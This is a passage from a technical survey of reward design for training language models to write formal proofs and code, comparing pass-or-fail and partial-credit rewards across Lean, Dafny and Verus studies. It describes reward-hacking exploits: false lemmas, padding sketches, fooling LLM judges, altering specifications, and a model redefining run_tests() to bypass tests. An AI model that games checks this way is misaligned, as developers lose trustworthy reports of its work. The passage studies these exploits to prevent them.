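An average would have ranked the plan with nine tiny lemmas first, even though its tenth lemma contains almost the whole theorem. The smooth maximum gives that plan almost no credit. It also lowers the score slightly for copies and gives 0 for a restated theorem, so it counters several of the exploits in the previous table.

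The formula alone, however, would reward false lemmas. Li and colleagues give the example of a lemma claiming that a list is empty and has a positive length. Like `assume(false)`, this contradiction proves the theorem immediately, but the lemma itself cannot be proved. The random tests are meant to catch such lemmas, and at least one lemma failed them in 32% to 46% of runs, depending on the benchmark. Lean also rejected 45% to 59% of individual splits because the lemmas did not yield a proof of the theorem. Li and colleagues don't say whether training made false lemmas more or less common, so these may be ordinary errors rather than exploits of the reward.

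Random tests are weakest for lemmas whose assumptions are rarely met. In the same example, the program finds the one number that appears exactly once in a list where every other number appears twice. Few random lists fit that description, and a list that doesn't fit can't disprove a lemma about those that do. A model could therefore make a false lemma pass the tests by adding a rare condition to it. A model could also learn to write short but difficult lemmas, since many famous open problems take only a few symbols to state. Li and colleagues acknowledge that counting operators is a purely syntactic measure. Both of these model behaviors are predictions.

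On one benchmark, the estimate of remaining difficulty predicted well which programs the model later verified. In a random pair of one verified and one unverified program, the verified one had the lower estimate about 90% of the time. But this compares different programs, and the estimate used here was not adjusted for the theorem's original size. Part of the match may therefore arise because programs with short specifications are easier to verify.

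When Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning for both tasks at once, the graded reward for splitting theorems dominated the pass-or-fail reward for proving lemmas, and the model stopped getting better at proving. So they used GRPO only for splitting and maintained the model's proving ability by fine-tuning it on successful proofs. On that benchmark's 189 tasks, reinforcement learning raised the success rate by 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points, or about two to six tasks, in a single training run. Most of the system's performance came from search and from the fine-tuning done before reinforcement learning.

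*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) sets the same requirement, that the hardest lemma must be easier than the theorem, but uses a language model to judge whether a sketch meets it. The model trained to write sketches earns +1 if the sketch has at least three lemmas, passes Lean's check, and gets at least 0.7 from the judge, and −1 otherwise. Before the judge scores the sketch, another model tries to prove or refute each lemma in ordinary mathematical language, and a single invalid lemma fails the whole sketch.

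This is a minimum rule applied to the truth of the lemmas instead of to their proofs. It gives more signal, because a sketch can earn +1 before anyone has proved any of its lemmas in Lean. It also has two predicted exploits. The sketch writer might learn to mislead the two language models that the reward depends on. It could also pad a good two-lemma plan with a trivial third lemma to reach the threshold of three, which would turn −1 into +1 unless the judge rejects the addition.

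The prover in the same system also works lemma by lemma and stores each lemma that Lean accepts, but it gets no reward for individual lemmas, only 1 for a complete proof and −1 otherwise. It could learn from this reward because ByteDance had removed the training problems that it could never solve or solved too often.

### Loop invariants in dependency order

Loop invariants play a similar role to lemmas in verifiers such as Dafny and Verus, and they depend on one another in the same way. TopoVerus, a 2026 system, uses these dependencies in its reward. Its anonymous paper, *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples*, describes a 32-billion-parameter model that repairs failed Verus proofs. The model writes a counterexample that explains the failure, then a reason for the repair, then the repaired program. Its reward, used with GRPO, is

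$$R = S_{\text{safe}}\big[\,G_{\text{format}}\,(R_{\text{pass}} + \lambda_{\text{dep}} R_{\text{dep}}) + \lambda_{\text{format}} R_{\text{format}}\,\big]$$

$R_{\text{pass}}$ is 1 if Verus accepts the program and 0 otherwise. The format terms reward the model for including all the required parts of the answer, and the λs are fixed weights. The safety gate $S_{\text{safe}}$ is 0, and so is the whole reward, if Lynette, the tool from AutoVerus that compares syntax trees, finds that the model changed the executable code or the specification.

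The partial credit is $R_{\text{dep}}$, which compares the model's invariants with a reference set:

$$R_{\text{dep}} = \underbrace{\frac{\text{reference invariants matched}}{\text{all reference invariants}}}_{\text{coverage}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{dependencies in the right order}}{\text{dependencies among matched invariants}}}_{\text{ordering}}$$

A dependency is in the right order if the model writes the prerequisite before the invariant that needs it. The ordering term leaves out invariants that depend on each other, and equals 1 if there are no dependencies to check.

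To find the dependencies, the system runs Verus on subsets of the reference invariants before training begins. If every subset that verifies and contains invariant X also contains invariant Y, then X depends on Y. This took about an hour for 531 programs, most of which have only a few invariants. To save time, the system skips any set that contains a smaller one that verified, assuming that adding an invariant can't break a working proof. An added invariant can break the proof if its own prerequisites are missing, so the dependency graph may be wrong in places.

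The paper's main example is a binary search, which finds where a number belongs in a sorted array by narrowing a range between two positions, `low` and `high`. It has five reference invariants. One bounds the array's length, and two keep `low` and `high` within the array. The last two, which depend on these bounds, state that everything left of `low` is smaller than the target and everything right of `high` is larger. The table shows what different answers would earn if each of the last two invariants depends on all three bounds.

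| Invariants, in the order written | Coverage | Ordering | $R_{\text{dep}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, `low`, `high`, left side, right side | 1 | 8/8 | 1 |
| Left side, right side, length, `low`, `high` | 1 | 2/8 | 0.25 |
| Left side, right side | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Length, `low`, `high`, right side with a wrong boundary | 0.8 | 5/5 | 0.8 |

The complete set in the wrong order earns less partial credit than two invariants without any of their prerequisites. Yet Verus considers a loop's invariants together, so their order normally makes no difference to the proof. If the complete set verifies, it also earns the 1 for passing, which limits the damage. The paper's argument for rewarding order is that it teaches the model to establish basic facts first, so that its counterexamples for later invariants are more informative. (The next section compares this reward with a pass-or-fail one.)

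The wrong boundary in the last row comes from the paper's account of a faulty repair. The correct invariant covers positions where `high < i`. The faulty one uses `high <= i`, so it also covers position `high`, which the search has not ruled out. With the array [1, 3, 5] and a target of 5, it can require 5 to be greater than 5.

$R_{\text{dep}}$ would still count this as a match. An invariant matches if it contains the reference text, or if its token overlap with the reference (the number of distinct tokens in both divided by the number in either) is at least 0.6. Here the overlap is at least 0.9, whether the text is split at spaces or at every symbol. The measure ignores token order, so `target > nums@[i]` and `nums@[i] > target` have the same tokens when split at every symbol, although they mean opposite things. Conversely, a correct invariant written differently from the reference invariants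 may not match any of them.

Verus rejects a program with a false invariant, so a false near-copy of a true invariant never earns the reward for passing. But in a group where every attempt fails, GRPO can reinforce the false invariant because it resembles the true one. It is unknown whether this happened in training, so the exploit is a prediction. Semantic probes, like those that Ma and colleagues take from a reference proof, would reject the reversed inequality but might not reject the wrong boundary. The invariant with the wrong boundary is stronger than the correct one, so a verifier can assume it and prove the reference invariant from it.

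The paper does measure the effect of the safety gate, which gives no reward to repairs that change the code or the specification. Before reinforcement learning, the model found repairs that Verus accepted for 54 of 63 validation problems, in 32 independent tries at each. For 15 of the 54, every accepted repair had changed the code or the specification. After training with the gate and the dependency reward, this was true of 7 out of 57. The gate made such repairs less common, but the developers still had to run Lynette on the trained model's answers.

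## Pass-or-fail and graded rewards compared in training

A graded reward that a model can exploit may still train a better prover than a pass-or-fail reward that gives no signal on hard problems. To test this, a developer has to train the same model once with each reward, keep everything else the same, and count the finished proofs. Two such comparisons from earlier sections did not favor partial credit. The models that Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues trained to write Lua did worse with it, and the tactic bonuses that Ji and colleagues tried made no clear difference. In the studies below, the graded reward did better, but by very different margins. Scores are percentages of problems solved.

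| Task | Source | Pass-or-fail | Graded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny code with its proof | Ma and colleagues | 71.0 | 93.5 | 28 of 124 programs |
| Dafny proof for finished code | Ma and colleagues | 75.2 | 76.7 | 2 of 129 programs |
| Lean proofs (MiniF2F, 64 attempts) | Kim and Yun | 57.9 | 59.2 | 3 of 244 theorems |
| Repair of Verus proofs | *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples* | 53.7 | 61.6 | 37 of 471 programs |
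| Contest programs checked by tests | Wang and colleagues | 31.6 | 40.4 | 8.8 points |

### Code with its proof, and the proof alone

Ma and colleagues trained the same 35-billion-parameter model with each reward, keeping the environment, hyperparameters and number of training steps the same. In the pass-or-fail version, a submission earned 1 if Dafny accepted it and it passed the integrity audit, and 0 otherwise. On code generation, the untrained model verified 82 of the 124 held-out programs. Pass-or-fail training raised this to 88, and graded training raised it to 116. On annotation repair, the model started at 87 of 129 and reached 97 with one reward and 99 with the other.

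The untrained model succeeded about equally often on code generation (66.1%) and annotation repair (67.4%), so a low initial success rate doesn't explain why partial credit helped more on code generation. If every program were equally hard, a 66% success rate would give about 96% of groups of eight attempts both a success and a failure, and fewer than one group in 5,000 would contain only failures. Ma and colleagues attribute their reward's advantage to groups in which every attempt fails, but this explanation works only if difficulty varies a lot between programs. A model that always solved two thirds of the programs and never solved the rest would have about the same average success rate, but a pass-or-fail reward would teach it nothing because every attempt in a group would receive the same reward. Code generation may be closer to this extreme than annotation repair. The share of groups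 with identical rewards in each pass-or-fail run would settle whether it is.

The graded reward also had fewer items to score in annotation repair. Most of those tasks have no hidden probes left after filtering, so partial credit depends on the few obligations that fail without annotations. When only one obligation fails, the reward is close to pass-or-fail. This can't be the full explanation, because the median DafnyBench specification has only two postconditions, so many code-generation tasks also have few items to score.

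Another possible reason is that the model can choose its code in code generation but not in annotation repair. When generating code, it can switch to a simpler algorithm if the first is hard to prove correct, and partial credit can reward the switch before the proof is complete. Annotation repair still left plenty of room for a better reward to help, since Claude Opus 4.7 verified 95.4% of the same programs.

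Besides giving partial credit, the graded reward subtracts points for altering the specification or assuming the claim to be proved. The pass-or-fail reward gives 0 to both cheating submissions and honest failures. The audit therefore determined what counted as a success in both versions, but only the graded version trained the model to produce honest failures rather than cheat. Some of the 28 extra programs may be due to these penalties. A run with the penalties and the completion bonus but without the obligation ratio would separate the effect of the penalties from that of partial credit.

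The two versions also used different proof specialists, because Ma and colleagues trained the one in the pass-or-fail version on a pass-or-fail reward. This probably made little difference, since the two specialists' scores on annotation repair differ by only two programs, and a graded run with no specialist verified 110 programs, 22 more than the pass-or-fail run with one.

Ma and colleagues tested each run on the held-out programs every five steps and reported the best checkpoint. Picking the highest of many scores on the same programs inflates the results for both rewards, and a lead of two programs could easily disappear with a different choice of checkpoint. The lead of 28 is much too large to disappear that way, at nearly five times the standard error from testing on only 124 programs. However, it comes from one training run per reward, and the standard error does not include the variation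 between runs. In the Lua experiments, comparable runs without partial credit differed by about three points on LiveCodeBench.

The graded model also improved on HumanEval-Dafny, a benchmark that was not used to choose the checkpoint. It verified 92.4% of code generation tasks, up from 67.9% before training. This makes it unlikely that the model had merely adapted to DafnyBench, although there is no HumanEval-Dafny score for a model trained with pass-or-fail rewards.

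### When almost nothing verifies

Partial credit should matter most when a model almost never succeeds. On SWE-Proof annotation repair, the 35-billion-parameter model verified 3.1% of held-out tasks before training and 68.8% after. Ma and colleagues call this their clearest evidence that partial credit lets training progress when almost nothing verifies.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they did not train a pass-or-fail model on this task. If the success rate were 3.1% on every problem, about 22% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success, which could be enough for a model to start learning. The Fortran model of Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues started at a 0.09% success rate and still learned from a pass-or-fail reward, although with groups of 32.

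Smaller models received the same graded reward on SWE-Proof and did not learn the task. The 1.7-billion-parameter model never verified a held-out program. The models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters peaked between 1.7% and 3.4% and had fallen back to zero by the end of their runs. Ma and colleagues extended the 14-billion-parameter run to 120 steps, but the model did not improve. Proofs in this benchmark involve rules about which parts of memory a function may access and definitions spread over several functions. A model that cannot write such a proof may still get credit for the easier obligations without producing a complete proof for training to reinforce.

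### Tactic credit added to the verdict

Kim and Yun trained each of two 7-billion-parameter Lean provers in three ways: on the verdict for the whole proof, on their tactic rewards, and on both together. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within 64 attempts.

| Model and benchmark | Before | Verdict only | Tactics only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, MiniF2F | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |
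| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 19.1 | 19.0 | 17.9 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, MiniF2F | 57.2 | 57.4 | 57.8 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet | 17.7 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 18.5 |

With 64 attempts, adding tactic credit to the pass-or-fail verdict raised scores by up to 1.3 points. With 32 attempts, the gains were 1.0 to 1.4 points on MiniF2F and 0.8 to 1.2 on ProofNet. None of the eight differences is negative, which suggests a small real effect. But the results for 32 and 64 attempts come from the same trained models, so the eight tests are not independent. The largest gain amounts to three or four theorems, and many of the scores have standard deviations of half a point or more.

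Training with tactic credit alone did little to improve STP-Lean's score on MiniF2F and lowered its score on ProofNet by more than a point. Kim and Yun explain that training on tactics alone lacks an overall objective, so the model converges too early. But their tactic reward does reflect whether the whole proof passed, because every tactic in a verified proof earns 1. The placement of the credit may matter more, since tactic rewards apply only to the first token of each tactic, whereas the ordinary GRPO advantage applies to every token in the proof.

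Kim and Yun report the final checkpoint of each run, which avoids the selection problem in the Dafny results. But they tested alternative penalties, token placements and time limits on the same two benchmarks. Their main settings are among the best performers, so part of the combined method's small lead may come from choosing settings that did well on these benchmarks.

### Invariant credit in Verus

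*Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples* provides a cleaner comparison, between two versions of the system it introduces, TopoVerus. One is trained on the pass-or-fail verdict alone, and the other also receives credit for matching reference invariants in dependency order. Both start from the same fine-tuned model, which solved 238 of the 471 test problems, and the reward formula applies the same safety gate to both. The pass-or-fail version solved 253 problems and the graded version solved 290. With three independent tries per problem, they solved 320 and 340.

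The next table breaks down the results for a single try. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| Test suite | Problems | Pass-or-fail | With invariant credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObfsBench | 266 | 156 | 186 |
| VeriCogen | 89 | 40 | 44 |
| VeruSAGE | 53 | 13 | 16 |
| Four smaller suites | 63 | 44 | 44 |

Of the 37 extra problems, 30 come from ObfsBench, whose programs have disguised variable names. On the 205 problems outside this suite, the graded version leads by 7. According to the paper, disguised names make memorised proof templates less useful, so a model that has learned which invariants to establish first has a greater advantage.

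Overlap between the training and test programs may also explain the difference in results. The developers computed invariant dependencies for a pool of 531 programs, including 266 obfuscated versions of VerusBench programs, the same number as in ObfsBench. They trained on 249 samples. If any of these overlap with the test suite, the comparison favours the graded reward, because rewarding the model for reproducing reference invariants gives it a hint that a pass-or-fail reward does not. Several obfuscated programs may also derive from the same original, so a model that learns to prove one could then solve several.

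The experiment has no version that gives credit for matching invariants alone, so even if the gain is real, the ordering part of the reward may not have contributed to it. Both versions also gave a small reward for using the required answer format, so failed attempts in the pass-or-fail version did not all score the same.

### Credit for passing some of the tests

Ordinary code tests resemble a fixed list of proof obligations, since both consist of many separate checks that the model cannot edit. Wang and colleagues compared several rewards by training Qwen3-8B on about 7,400 contest problems with an average of 104 tests each. The model had up to four turns per problem and saw the test results after each one. The rewards included their own method, VeRPO, which gives more weight to rarely passed tests and less to large clusters of similar ones. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

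| Reward | Codeforces | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for passing every test, otherwise 0 | 31.61 | 30.50 |
| Share of tests passed | 29.41 | 29.64 |
| Weighted tests only | 37.62 | 31.14 |
| Reward for passing every test, reduced for extra turns | 34.68 | 30.64 |
| Weighted tests plus the reduced reward (VeRPO) | 40.44 | 33.07 |

Rewarding the plain share of tests passed did worse than pass-or-fail on both benchmarks, even though it left far fewer groups without a signal. Under pass-or-fail, 60% to 70% of groups had identical rewards, and so no signal, throughout training. With VeRPO, the figure was below 25% for most of the run. Giving more groups a signal therefore helped only when the reward was higher for the right programs.

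Partial credit accounts for 5.8 points of VeRPO's 8.8-point lead on Codeforces. The other 3.1 came from its other changes, since VeRPO without partial credit, the fourth row of the table, still reached 34.68. Two cruder kinds of partial credit, the plain share of tests passed and a version weighted by difficulty but not by clustering, scored only about 0.4 to 1.1 points higher than the reward for passing every test.

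The gain also depended on the benchmark and the setting. Across all six benchmarks, VeRPO beat the pass-or-fail reward by an average of 3.1 points when the model had several turns and by 1.3 when it had one. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the lead on Codeforces was 2.9 points. The result for a second model supports the direction of the effect, though not its size.

VeRPO normally leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Restoring it reduced the Codeforces score from 40.44 to 38.05. This fits the earlier argument that the division exaggerates small differences between failed attempts, although it did far less damage here than in the household-task experiment.

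### Whether partial credit leads to more hacking

The studies above measure success, but a model could solve more problems while also cheating more often. In Ma and colleagues' largest graded runs, audit failures fell almost to zero, but the reward also included penalties for cheating. The TopoVerus figures on repairs that alter the code compare the graded model with the fine-tuned model it started from, not with one trained on pass-or-fail rewards. Neither result isolates the effect of grading on cheating.

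Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this directly in a coding environment with a deliberate loophole. Qwen3-4B could redefine `run_tests()` to bypass the tests without solving the problem. One reward was given only if all the tests passed, and the other was proportional to the number passed. They ran each experiment with ten random seeds, many more than in any of the proof comparisons.

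The models discovered the loophole at about the same time under both rewards. Hacking then took over slightly later with the graded reward, because the first 50 hacks received a lower advantage when partly correct programs had raised the group's mean reward. The delay was not statistically significant, and by the end of training the models hacked almost the same amount under both rewards.

As a simplified example, suppose one program in a group of eight gets a reward of 1 by hacking, and the other seven, which don't hack, get 0. The hack's advantage is +2.65. If the other seven instead get 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 for the tests they pass, the hack's advantage falls to about +1.66. Each update then reinforces the hack less, although it still gets the highest reward in the group.

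This loophole earns full marks under either reward, like an undetected `assume(false)` in a proof. In this experiment, therefore, partial credit did little to encourage or prevent a complete exploit. The experiment does not cover exploits of the partial credit itself, such as deleting a function that fails to verify or printing a fixed string, which a pass-or-fail reward would give no credit for. The pass-or-fail version also included some partial credit, since both versions gave 0.5 for code that compiled and 3 for passing every test.

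Wong and colleagues found one problem that occurred only with graded rewards. In two runs, one with the loophole and one without, the model's answers suddenly grew until all of them hit the length limit, and their quality collapsed. The researchers suspect that on hard problems, some long and useless answers ranked above partly correct ones within a group. GRPO's usual division by length, which weakens the penalty per token on long answers, may have made this worse.

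### Easier problems and more attempts

A developer who wants to avoid partial credit can instead try to get more complete successes, most simply by including problems that the model already solves sometimes. Suppose a model solves 900 problems 0.1% of the time and another 100 problems 20% of the time. Its average success rate is about 2%, close to where Tan's first Dafny run began. With eight attempts at each problem, about 7 of the 900 hard groups and 83 of the 100 easier ones would contain both successes and failures. Starting with the easier problems would raise the share of useful groups from 9% to 83% without changing the reward.

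The Fortran model started learning in much this way, from a few early successes on easier problems. Tan's model learned much less once filtering had removed easy tasks. Ma and colleagues found that the choice of problems could matter more than the grading. Their 4-billion-parameter model learned almost nothing from SWE-Proof annotation repair, but on DafnyBench the same kind of task and reward raised its success rate from 26.6% to 51.6%. These results show that a model needs some problems it can solve, but not that presenting the same problems from easiest to hardest works better than mixing them.

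Sampling more attempts per problem also finds more successes, but the number of attempts needed rises quickly as the success rate falls. An even chance of at least one success takes 69 attempts at a success rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. Wang and colleagues used ten attempts per problem, each with up to four turns, and the rewards within most of their pass-or-fail groups were still identical.

Larger groups also take a lot of computing time in verified programming. One training step for Ma and colleagues' largest model took about an hour on 32 graphics cards. Updating the model took just over half of that hour, and generating the attempts took about a third. Both times grow with the number of attempts, so doubling the group size would nearly double the length of a step. Larger groups make the most sense for problems that the model solves occasionally.

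### Fine-tuning and outside help

Fine-tuning a model on existing proofs before reinforcement learning can help it solve more problems. Kim and Yun found that DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5's proofs were initially too poor for reinforcement learning, so they first fine-tuned the model on 500,000 examples. This raised the share of MiniF2F problems it solved within 64 attempts from 47.5% to 57.2%. Reinforcement learning then added at most 0.6 percentage points, whether the reward was pass-or-fail or graded.

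The content of the examples matters too. The TopoVerus developers fine-tuned one model to reason about a failed proof in ordinary prose and another to describe a specific counterexample before repairing the proof. The first solved 39.3% of the test problems and the second 50.5%. This 11.2-point gap is larger than the later 7.9-point gap between the two rewards.

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse. When Ma and colleagues trained their largest model to reproduce the benchmark's own solutions, its success rate fell from 66.1% to 53.2% on code generation and from 67.4% to 60.9% on annotation repair. They point out that a finished proof does not show which repair to try when the current one is failing. Their model already verified about two thirds of the programs by correcting errors over several turns, but the fine-tuning examples contained only a single turn. They did not apply reinforcement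 learning to the fine-tuned model, so the result is weak evidence about how well fine-tuning prepares a model for it.

A second model can supply successes during training instead. In 16,250 logged code generation episodes, the proof specialist turned 1,874 failures into verified programs, which raised the success rate from 59.8% to 71.3%. These successes are as useful under a pass-or-fail reward as under a graded one, because Dafny still has to accept the complete program. But in the direct comparison, the pass-or-fail version also had a specialist and did far worse than the graded one.

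### Partial credit that ends during training

Developers can also use partial credit to get training started and remove it once the model begins to finish proofs. Ren and colleagues did something similar with their reward for keeping planned lemmas, but they gave no results from a run that used the reward throughout training.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* reports a household-task experiment in which fading out the extra reward, whether slowly or quickly, did worse than training without it, which is a reason for caution about fading out partial credit. GRPO's division by the standard deviation largely cancels a gradual fade, so a developer would have to switch the credit off at a chosen point or leave out the division.

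Another option would be to stop giving partial credit on each problem once the model has fully solved it. Partial proofs would still earn credit on unsolved problems, but not on theorems the model can finish. However, because the same model works on all the problems, a habit it picks up on the unsolved ones, such as writing easy lemmas, could spread to the rest.

### Developers who do without partial credit

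Some developers have decided against partial credit. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues dropped it after seeing their models exploit it, and Ji and colleagues did so after their bonuses brought no improvement. ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 rewards its prover only for complete proofs, and AlphaProof trains only on finished proofs and disproofs. These systems rely on search, larger groups of attempts or carefully chosen problems to get enough successes.
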